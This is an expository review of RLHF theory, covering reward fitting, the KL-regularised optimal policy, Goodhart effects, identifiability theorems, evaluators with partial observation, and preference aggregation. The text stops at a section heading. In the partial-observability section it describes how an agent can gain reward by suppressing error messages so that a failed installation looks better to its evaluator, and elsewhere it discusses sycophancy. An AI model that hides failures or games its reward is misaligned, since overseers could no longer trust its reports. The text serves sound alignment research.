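# Optimising a learned reward and its formal relation to human intent

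## From human intent to a trained policy: the steps and the terms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare outputs of the system, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system until its outputs score well under that model. Developers of language models use RLHF to turn programs that continue a text into assistants that follow instructions. The mathematics of the last step concerns the predicted score, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that a system with a higher score does more of what people wanted.

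### Comparisons and a fitted reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives each action a number, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. This suits Atari games, which come with a score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give scrambling an egg as an example of a task it does not suit, because the programmer would have to compute the reward from the robot's sensors, and a simple formula will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. They instead had contractors compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips and pick the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. A neural network learned to predict these choices and then supplied the reward. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

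*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language models, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to instructions in general. For the second paper, 40 contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, which OpenAI's GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using only the reward model's score for each output. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

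AI judges now often replace human ones, and in mathematics and coding a program can frequently check the answer, which removes the need to learn a reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regard checkable rewards as a complement to human feedback, not a replacement, because a checker captures only a narrow notion of quality and leaves out tone, safety and helpfulness. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists uses of reward models besides training, including reranking, filtering, automated evaluation and, increasingly, the control of agents.

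A pile of comparisons is not yet a reward. To get from one to the other, most developers use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y1 and y2 for two answers, and r for a score. Then the probability that a person prefers y1 is

P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r(x, y1)) / [exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2))] = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means that people choose the better answer about 73% of the time, a lead of three points about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points likewise predicts how often one player beats another. Fitting the reward means choosing the network's parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. The result is the learned reward, r̂.

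The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot show whether the answers were all good or all bad. The scale of the scores depends on how consistently the judges choose, so the fitted differences would grow if people chose more consistently between the same answers. People also make some mistakes however much better one clip is than the other, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of the responses were random.

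### Optimising the policy

The language model is now the policy, π, which assigns a probability to every possible answer. Training starts from a base policy, π0, usually the model that has learned to imitate written answers. Simply maximising r̂ tends to go wrong, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from π0. For a single prompt (and with x left out from here on) the objective is to maximise

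J(π) = E_π[r̂(y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π0).

E_π is the average over answers drawn from π. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π0), is the average under π of log(π(y)/π0(y)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours answers that were rare under π0. The weight λ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a small λ means strong optimisation.

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent, because their labellers judged only style.

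This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) is proportional to π0(y) · exp(r̂(y)/λ).

The proof takes a few lines. Let Z be the sum of π0(y)·exp(r̂(y)/λ) over all answers, and let q(y) = π0(y)·exp(r̂(y)/λ)/Z, which is the claimed solution with its probabilities scaled to add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r̂(y) = λ log(q(y)/π0(y)) + λ log Z. Put this into the objective and it becomes

J(π) = λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ q).

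The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal. So q is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) presents the argument this way. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, adds the necessary condition that the average of exp(r̂(y)/λ) under π0 be finite, which holds whenever r̂ is bounded above. Physicists know the same formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists knew it years before language models. Dymetman recounts that people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

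In the exact solution, each extra λ points of learned reward multiply an answer's odds by e, about 2.7. An answer that π0 never gives stays at probability zero whatever its score. A real network trained for a finite time only approximates the formula, so a theorem about the exact solution applies to an idealised policy. Rafailov and colleagues also invert the formula to show that any policy π is optimal for the reward λ log(π(y)/π0(y)), plus a constant for each prompt. A developer can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons without training a separate reward model, and the policy itself then encodes the learned reward.

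### Intent, judgement and the learned score

Three quantities are easy to run together here.

Human intent, U, is what the people concerned want from the system, written as a number for each outcome. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) define the alignment problem as getting an agent to behave in accordance with its user's intentions. They assume that a machine can learn those intentions accurately enough, and set aside the question of whose intentions should count.

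The judged reward, h, is the score implied by the judgements people actually give. It can differ from U even when the judges are careful. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The judges saw a flat picture, and the hand learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. Judges also disagree with one another. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts for sentiment, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with their hired labellers 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than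 to human values in general.

The learned reward, r̂, is the network's estimate of h from a limited number of comparisons. More data can shrink the estimation error, r̂ − h, at least on answers like those the judges saw. It does not reduce the judgement error, h − U, and even unlimited feedback can leave parts of U undetermined.

Now write Δf for the change in the average of any quantity f when the new policy replaces the base policy. Since U = r̂ − (r̂ − h) − (h − U) for every answer, the same holds for the changes:

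ΔU = Δr̂ − Δ(r̂ − h) − Δ(h − U).

This equation is an identity, so it always holds, and it helps locate where a gain can be lost. The first term on the right, Δr̂, is at least λ·KL(π ‖ π0), and so never negative, because the exact solution scores at least as high on J as the base policy does. Whether people get more of what they wanted depends on how much of the rise in r̂ is growth in the two errors.

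A made-up case shows the mechanism. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and λ = 1.

| Answer | Base probability | r̂ | h | U | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but brief | 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 28% |
| Correct and thorough | 30% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 38% |
| Confident and wrong | 10% | 3 | 2 | 0 | 34% |

The average learned reward rises by 0.56. Estimation error accounts for 0.24 of this and judgement error for 0.49, so U falls by about 0.16. Both errors existed before training, but on an answer that the base policy seldom gave. Training did harm by moving probability onto that answer. With λ = 0.25, the wrong answer has about 95% of the probability. The same error on all three answers would have done no harm, because it would have cancelled in every Δ.

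The identity assumes that U exists and that it shares a scale with h and r̂. A shift that depends only on the prompt cancels, because both policies face the same prompts, but a difference in units does not. The unit of h comes from how consistently people choose, and there is no reason intent should be measured in that unit, so somebody has to decide how many points of h equal one point of U. That U exists at all is a stronger assumption. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, list among the premises of RLHF that human preferences exist and can all be measured, and note that some behavioural economists deny that preferences exist.

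### Goodhart's law

The general worry predates machine learning. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in an article on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its usual wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

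Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, report a recent example from simulated robotics, in which a planner searches sampled actions for those that a learned reward rates highly. The reward predicted the labels on held-out comparisons with an accuracy of 0.75 to 0.97, but searching harder against it cut the true return (the score on the task's real objective) by up to 76%. In a drawer-opening task, the planner succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with rewards learned from human labels, while the imitation policy it started from had succeeded in 10 of 10. Accuracy on held-out comparisons mostly measures r̂ − h on the answers or actions that people labelled, whereas search selects actions outside that set.

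As a saying, Goodhart's law does not specify how much optimisation makes a measure fail, or whether some measures remain reliable under optimisation. In many experiments, the true reward at first rises with the learned reward and only later falls.

### What a formal link could mean

Someone who claims a formal link between learned reward and intent could be claiming any of the following:

1. The same ranking: whenever one policy has a higher average r̂ than another, it also has a higher average U.
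2. Low regret: the trained policy falls only slightly short, in average U, of the best policy available.
3. Improvement: the trained policy has a higher average U than the base policy, so ΔU > 0.
4. No disaster, with high probability: the chance that U drops below some floor is at most a small number δ. The chance may concern the policy's answers, or the luck of which feedback the developers happened to collect.

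If the rankings agree, then whichever policy is best on r̂ is also best on U. This is a demanding requirement for a fitted reward, and most guarantees are weaker. One of these weaker guarantees can hold while another fails. If the best policy earns 100 and the base policy earns 97, a trained policy that earns 95 has low regret but is worse than the base policy. A policy that climbs from 10 to 20 has improved but still has very high regret. A policy can also have an excellent average even if one answer in ten thousand causes harm. The distinction matters in practice. The safest remedy that Bakshi and Bose tested kept 86–94% of the imitation policy's return on two tasks, which is far better than never opening the drawer, but the search brought no improvement over doing no search.

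These claims are only about how well a policy's behaviour scores on U, not about its motives. A policy trained on r̂ need not pursue r̂, or any goal at all.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theorem holds in every case that meets its assumptions, including systems that nobody has built yet, and a single counterexample rules out a general guarantee. But a proof cannot establish that a given company's judges, prompts and reward model meet those assumptions, some of which concern U, which nobody can inspect.

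Experiments can measure quantities that theorems assume. In one common design, a model serves as the true reward, both labelling the comparisons and scoring the finished policy. Ziegler and colleagues ran an early version in which a classifier of product reviews replaced the human, and found that 20,000 to 60,000 of its answers were enough to train a policy nearly as well as direct access to the classifier. This design is good for studying estimation error. But because the labels and the final score come from the same model, h equals U by construction, so the experiment cannot measure the judgement error that people would introduce, however large.

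Evaluation by human judges reintroduces judgement error, and measuring that error requires a standard other than their own opinion. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers who had trained it, since success then shows only a good fit to h. Questions with known answers can provide a separate standard. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the models of Ouyang and colleagues gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. This is evidence of a gain that does not depend on the labellers' approval, but only in the part of intent that such a test can check.

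Observations of deployed models involve real users and pressures that no experimenter thought to include, but they usually lack a controlled comparison. Casper and colleagues faced this problem with sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Models show it before any training on human feedback, and RLHF can make it worse, but how much of it RLHF causes remained unclear. No one records U in deployment, either. Companies log ratings, complaints and usage, and a user who has been misled may well leave a good rating.

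## Theorems on what one person's feedback reveals about intent

Suppose that one person has a fixed intent, that a reward function R captures it completely, and that the person answers an unlimited number of questions. There is then no estimation error or disagreement between people, so anything still unknown about R is due to the limits of the feedback itself. How much remains unknown depends on the kind of feedback and on what developers assume about how a person's wants lead to their choices.

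### Rewards that produce the same data

Different reward functions can produce exactly the same data, and then no amount of data will separate them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward R into data f(R). For comparisons, f(R) is the full list of probabilities with which the person prefers one clip to another. Two rewards belong to the same group when f gives the same data for both, and a learning algorithm can at best end up somewhere in the right group. Let g(R) be whatever the developers want to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless exactly when

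f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2).

The same data can therefore suffice for one use and fall short for another.

For single answers to a prompt, the Bradley–Terry model meets this condition because unlimited comparisons recover every difference between scores, and the constant they leave undetermined does not affect the policy.

When an agent acts over many steps, more reward functions can produce the same ranking of policies. The reward R(s, a, s′) is assigned to a transition, in which action a leads from state s to state s′. A discount factor γ shrinks later rewards at each step, and the return G is the sum of the discounted rewards. Three kinds of change to R preserve the ranking of policies.

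Potential shaping gives every state a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. For example, suppose a household robot with discount factor γ = 0.9 starts in the hall and is rewarded for making tea in the kitchen. The kitchen has a potential of 4, and the hall and the end of the task have a potential of 0. Entering the kitchen adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to the reward. Leaving on the next step subtracts 4, which is discounted to 3.6, so the two changes cancel. The changes also cancel if the robot stays longer, because each step spent in the kitchen subtracts 0.4, which makes up for the heavier discount on leaving later.

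S′-redistribution changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average the same. Suppose that pressing a button leads to a win or a loss with equal probability. A press is worth 5 points on average whether a win earns 10 and a loss 0, or a win earns 0 and a loss 10. How readily a person presses the button reveals this average, but not which result the person was hoping for. Asking the person to compare a clip of a win with a clip of a loss would reveal which result they preferred.

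Positive scaling multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. Rewards of 1 for a clean floor and 5 for an unbroken vase rank all policies the same way as rewards of 2 and 10. With a KL penalty, however, scale affects the optimal policy, because doubling r̂ has the same effect as halving λ.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the list of three changes is complete. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other. Agreement on the whole ranking, the most demanding link between r̂ and U, therefore requires knowing R only up to these changes.

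The results of Skalse and colleagues show how close various kinds of unlimited data come to this:

| Data | What stays open in R |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible transitions, plus scale at least; in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
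| Preferences between gambles over whole episodes | The same as for noisy comparisons of whole episodes, plus scale |
| The behaviour of a noisily rational person | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |

Here "noisy" means that the judge errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with a known degree of consistency. Such a judge reveals more than one who never errs. Suppose that tea is worth 4 to someone, nothing is worth 0, and water is worth either 3 or 1. A robot may have to choose between bringing water for certain and taking an even chance of tea or nothing. The gamble is worth 2 on average, so water is the better choice only if it is worth 3. A judge who never errs ranks tea above water and water above nothing in both cases, so these rankings can't show the robot which option is better. A noisy judge prefers tea to water 73% of the time if water is worth 3 and 95% of the time if it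 is worth 1, so the frequency of that preference distinguishes the two cases.

Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited repetition. Developers could avoid this dependence by asking people to choose between gambles directly. However, this replaces an assumption about people's mistakes with the assumption that they weigh risks consistently, which they often do not.

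Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can also become harmful in another. Suppose that people press the button in a simulator, where it wins half the time, but it wins 90% of the time in deployment. A reward of −126.25 for winning and 136.25 for losing averages 5 in the simulator, so it fits the same behaviour as the person's true reward of 10 for winning and 0 for losing. In deployment it averages −100, while the true reward averages 9. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the original data perfectly can have any average in the new environment. The theorem applies to data that depend on the reward only through such averages, which includes demonstrations but not comparisons of individual outcomes.

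Observing people in several environments reduces the ambiguity about their reward. If a person values a press at 5 in the simulator and at 9 in the real world, the only rewards that fit are 10 for a win and 0 for a loss. Skalse and colleagues also proved that two data sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone, unless one contains all the information in the other. But within one environment most sources leave similar ambiguities, so observing people in new environments seems more promising than asking them new types of question.

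### When nobody knows how choices follow from wants

These results assume a known rule that maps a person's reward to their choices. Real people are biased, forgetful and sometimes mistaken about the facts, so it would be useful to learn the rule and the reward together from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this cannot be done from behaviour alone.

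They call the rule a planner: a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy p(R). It contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. To give the observer every advantage, they assume perfect knowledge of the person's policy π, so that further watching adds nothing. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the evidence if p(R) = π. At least three very different pairs always are:

- A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else.
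- A planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same reward function multiplied by −1.
- A planner that ignores rewards and outputs π regardless, with a reward of 0 for everything.

Someone who turns down dessert every evening may want to avoid it, may crave it but always act against their own wishes, or may have no wishes about it at all. Each explanation combines a reward function (what the person wants) with a planner (how those wants lead to actions), and each predicts the behaviour perfectly. Any reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

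Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy an AI system follows when it has to act on such evidence, there is some candidate reward under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual response is to prefer the simplest. The paper's main result is that simplicity is not enough to identify what a person wants. The paper measures the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Adding the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward" to the program for any compatible pair, including the simplest, produces π. Another short instruction turns π into any of the three pairs above, so each of these is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. The reversed pair (−p, −R), where −p(R) means p(−R), is also compatible, because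 the two minus signs cancel. It takes only a few more symbols to describe than (p, R), so a preference for simplicity cannot separate what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the correct pair is more complex than the three degenerate ones. A realistic planner would have to contain a great deal of detail about human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, shift what people will pay for goods, and they seem to shift it more for chocolate than for wine. The planner would need to specify by how much. The proven part holds only if the programming language can express the basic operations briefly. In a language contrived to encode the correct pair as a single symbol, choosing the simplest pair would select the correct one.

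The same reversal applies to comparisons. A judge with scores r who tends to choose the better answer leaves the same records as a judge with scores −r who tends to choose the worse one, so the records cannot exclude the second judge. Developers exclude that judge by assuming that people usually choose what they want. This is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a premise about rewards or rationality that observation cannot supply. They see such assumptions as the way to make progress. People routinely infer each other's wishes and often agree about them, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

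This reply seems right to me as far as it goes.

Almost nobody doubts the premise that people usually choose what they want, and it is enough to rule out −R. It helps much less with consistent biases, where a judge reliably prefers the wrong answer. Addressing those requires a more exact premise.

### Slightly wrong models of behaviour

How exact it has to be is the subject of Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour. Suppose that the algorithm assumes a behavioural model f, which turns a reward into a policy, while people really behave according to g. The algorithm sees g(R2), where R2 is the person's true reward, and settles on some R1 with f(R1) = g(R2). Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

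1. Whenever f(R1) = g(R2), the distance between R1 and R2 is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R1) = f(R2), the distance is also at most ε, so the algorithm would do well if its model were correct.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce, so the algorithm never meets behaviour that its model rules out.
4. f and g really do differ.

Their main distance runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite order.

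The usual models are fragile by this standard. No continuous behavioural model guarantees an error below 1 when the observed policy can be slightly off. For example, a noisily rational person who values one action 0.01 points above another takes it 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point in the observed policy reverses the inferred preference. The large error is less alarming than it seems in this case, because the distance ignores scale and the person has almost nothing at stake.

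Errors in the discount factor are harder to dismiss. Suppose that, in the robot example, the kitchen has a potential of 10,000 and the algorithm assumes γ = 0.90 while the person's discount factor is 0.89. Under the assumed value, the shaped reward and the original fit the behaviour equally well. Under the person's value, the bonus and the charge no longer cancel, leaving (0.90 − 0.89) × 10,000 = 100 points for every arrival in the kitchen, which would swamp any reward for the tea. A smaller mismatch can do as much damage, because the potential can be arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate proved that, as long as actions affect what happens next, even the slightest mismatch in γ rules out any error bound below 0.5. S′-redistribution gives the same result for a slightly wrong model of the environment's transition probabilities.

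One parameter is an exception. Misjudging how noisy people are does no damage to the ranking, because it only rescales the inferred reward.

These are worst-case results, and the damaging rewards in them can be bizarre. An algorithm that considers only a restricted set of rewards might never infer a kitchen potential of 10,000. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions, but warn that the set must still contain the true reward. They also suggest a more probabilistic definition of robustness. Better behavioural models are another option. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer synthesis, cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee for approximately correct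 models, but they don't establish how well such models do on ordinary tasks.

The standard models also assume that people already know how to get what they want. This assumption fails for a viewer who is still finding out which films they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person. The person receives rewards and improves over time, while the observer sees only the person's actions.

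In one version, the person is a no-regret learner, meaning their average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best action by guessing that it is the person's latest choice. For rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1. In general, the observer cannot learn more than the best action, because a person who always takes the same action behaves identically whether they value it far above the others or value all of them equally.

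In the other version, the person takes each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its estimated reward, and the estimates converge to the truth. An observer can then recover the whole reward function from how often the person chooses each action. If someone chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%, an observer who knows how consistently they choose can take logarithms of the ratios and place thrillers 0.69 points above comedies and comedies 1.10 points above westerns. As with tea and water, the observer can measure strength of preference only because people sometimes choose the lesser option. Early experiments distort the frequencies, but their share of the data shrinks. If the learner's accumulated error grows like √T over T steps, the observer's grows only a little faster, and the average error per step goes to zero. The guarantee weakens when the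 person rarely takes some action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that this version still doesn't model human limitations realistically, and they leave as conjectures whether an observer can also match the person's choice probabilities efficiently.

### Evaluators who see only part of the outcome

People who judge AI systems may know exactly what they want but not know what happened. Leon Lang's blog post about *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists assumptions under which comparisons would yield a safe reward: preferences come from a reward function, all evaluators share it, they are competent to judge the behaviour, and they see everything that matters. The paper drops only the last assumption.

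Their evaluator sees an observation o instead of the full state sequence s, forms a belief B(s | o) about which sequence produced it, and scores the observation by the average return under that belief. If the learning algorithm makes the standard assumption that the evaluator saw everything, it learns this score, up to a constant, from unlimited comparisons. Here U is the true return G, and h is the evaluator's score G_obs. Since the learned reward matches h up to a constant, any harm comes only from errors in the evaluator's judgement.

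Lang and colleagues split that error in two. For each sequence, overestimation is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and underestimation the amount by which it falls short, with zero in place of any negative value. Averaged over a policy's behaviour,

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation.

If one policy has the highest true value, another has the highest apparent value, and neither has both, then apparent value minus true value is larger for the second policy. The second policy must therefore have more overestimation than the first, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation and the decrease in underestimation overjustification. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, but not that the agent intends to deceive.

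An agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log illustrates both problems. The agent can redirect error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. In this example, a visible error is worth −5 to the evaluator, a hidden failure −6, and an installation never attempted 0. An evaluator who sees no message, and thinks a hidden failure and an installation never attempted are each 50% likely, gives the log a score of −3. The agent therefore scores better by hiding the error than by showing it, although the evaluator is worse off. This incentive disappears only if the evaluator thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above five in six. Too much suspicion causes overjustification instead. If a successful installation leaves no message by default and the evaluator takes the lack of a message to mean that the task was skipped, the agent learns to print long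 logs that the evaluator would rather not see. In small simulations with an artificial evaluator, the learned behaviour switched almost exactly where the theory predicted.

An evaluator who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it would not be misled on average, even without seeing anything. Nobody evaluates a new system from that position. A more practical reply is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the learning algorithm. If the algorithm knows B, it can ask which returns would have led this evaluator, with these beliefs, to make these choices. Lang and colleagues proved that the choices then determine G up to a constant and a remaining set of changes, which they call the ambiguity:

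ker B ∩ im Γ.

The kernel, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under each of the evaluator's beliefs. The image, im Γ, contains the returns formed by adding up rewards for individual states. A change must belong to both to go undetected in the feedback.

In the example with hidden errors, the evaluator's choices leave the return ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. A learned reward could rate success with suppressed errors absurdly high and success without suppression correspondingly low, and still fit every comparison. In the example with long logs, there is no ambiguity, so the choices determine the return. Lang and colleagues tested the corrected algorithm in four configurations where the standard one failed, and it found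 the best policy in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the theory left ambiguity there as well.

They also proved that, where the ambiguity is zero, the error in the inferred return is at most proportional to the error in the assumed beliefs, provided the latter is small enough. This is consistent with the fragility that Skalse and Abate found, because zero ambiguity excludes the large invisible changes that caused the problem with the discount factor, and the evaluator's choices still follow a known formula. The constant in the bound can also be very large when some change to the returns is almost invisible. In the blog post, Lang cautions that the ambiguity will usually not be zero.

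No evaluator has beliefs about every detail of a long sequence of computer states, either. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proposed modelling beliefs about the features people care about instead, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea. Suppose an evaluator wants code that works and has no security holes, but misses a hole in a program and gives the program full marks. If the system takes the marks at face value, it learns that such holes are fine. It can avoid this mistake by accounting for the evaluator's belief that the program was secure. It can then learn how much holes matter from comparisons in which the evaluator did notice one, and apply that weight to the hole they missed.

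The inference succeeds if every change in the weights that preserves all of the evaluator's judgements also preserves the true values. An evaluator who never notices a hole in any program fails this test, because none of their judgements depends on the weight on holes. The inference can also work without exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, using a richer model that passes the same test and covers the evaluator's model, meaning that it can represent both the features they care about and what they believe about them. The paper suggests building such models from the internal representations of large AI models. The theorems don't establish whether those representations contain what evaluators value and believe in a form that a learning algorithm can use, which is an empirical question.

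## Results on feedback from many people, and on intent that no single reward expresses

The 40 contractors who ranked answers for Ouyang and colleagues did not all want the same things, and neither do the people who use the finished model. We therefore have to decide whose intent U represents before we can ask whether the learned reward matches human intent U. Theorists usually define U as the average utility of some population, which assumes that one person's gain can offset another's loss at a known rate and ignores how the gains are spread. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), compares an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the first answer has higher Nash welfare, which is the product of the utilities, and we can't determine from feedback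 about answers which rule is right.

### What standard training averages

Developers usually pool comparisons without recording in the reward model's input who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for this and anything else that affects the feedback but is missing from the input. They proved that a reward fitted to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn alternative.

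The proof is short. Suppose that there are unlimited comparisons and that every answer can have its own score. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry fit to zero gives, for each answer y,

average over z of σ(r̂(y) − r̂(z)) = Borda(y).

The left side increases with r̂(y), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The equation does not depend on how much anyone gains or loses.

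Suppose that 60% of people gain 1 unit of utility from getting answer A instead of answer B, that 40% lose 10, and that everyone picks the answer that is better for them. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so its learned score is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than B's. Yet replacing B with A changes average utility by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. If the base policy gives each answer half the time and λ = 0.1, the trained policy gives A about 98% of the time, and average utility falls by about 1.6. The error is part of h − U even though nobody misjudged the answers, so more data would not remove it.

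The result depends on how people choose. If each person errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the 60% pick A 73% of the time and the 40% almost never do. A then wins 44% of comparisons, so the learned reward correctly favours B. As with tea and water, noise in people's choices reveals how strong their preferences are, but only up to a point. If the majority gained 3 from A instead of 1, A would win 57% of comparisons and the learned reward would favour it, even though A would still lower average utility by 2.2.

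Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda ranking matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. Random carelessness might satisfy this condition, but a need that only some people have, and that only some answers meet, does not. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little time but does great harm to poorer students. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data.

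With three or more answers, the ranking also depends on which alternatives are in the data. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe five people choosing a colour. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Counting pairwise wins gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest learned reward although three of the five put blue first. Without green, blue would beat red three to two.

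Green behaves like a slightly worse paraphrase of red, since everyone ranks the two next to each other. Language models produce many paraphrases, so the number of near-copies in a sample can decide which answer scores higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, though it requires a definition of how close two answers are. They also point out that many developers collect several votes per pair and keep only the majority's choice. This apparent data cleaning changes the voting rule to one that counts the majority contests each answer wins, and blue wins again.

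The Borda rule also rewards lying. If the three people who like blue claimed to rank red last, the count would be blue 6, green 5 and red 4, and blue would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution indicates that hidden context matters for that answer. They tested this on a dataset in which judges rated half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with no labels to show the model which was which. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot.

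| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, all data, without caution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, all data, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the value that an answer has only a 1% probability of falling below. The last two rows use the same model, so the improvement comes from caution and not from learning a distribution by itself. Caution settles disagreement by giving most weight to whoever rates an answer worst. That suits dangerous requests, but it would also suppress an answer that a small minority hates and everyone else needs. The experiment tested only how reward models rank answers and did not train a chatbot on those models.

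### How much average utility training can lose

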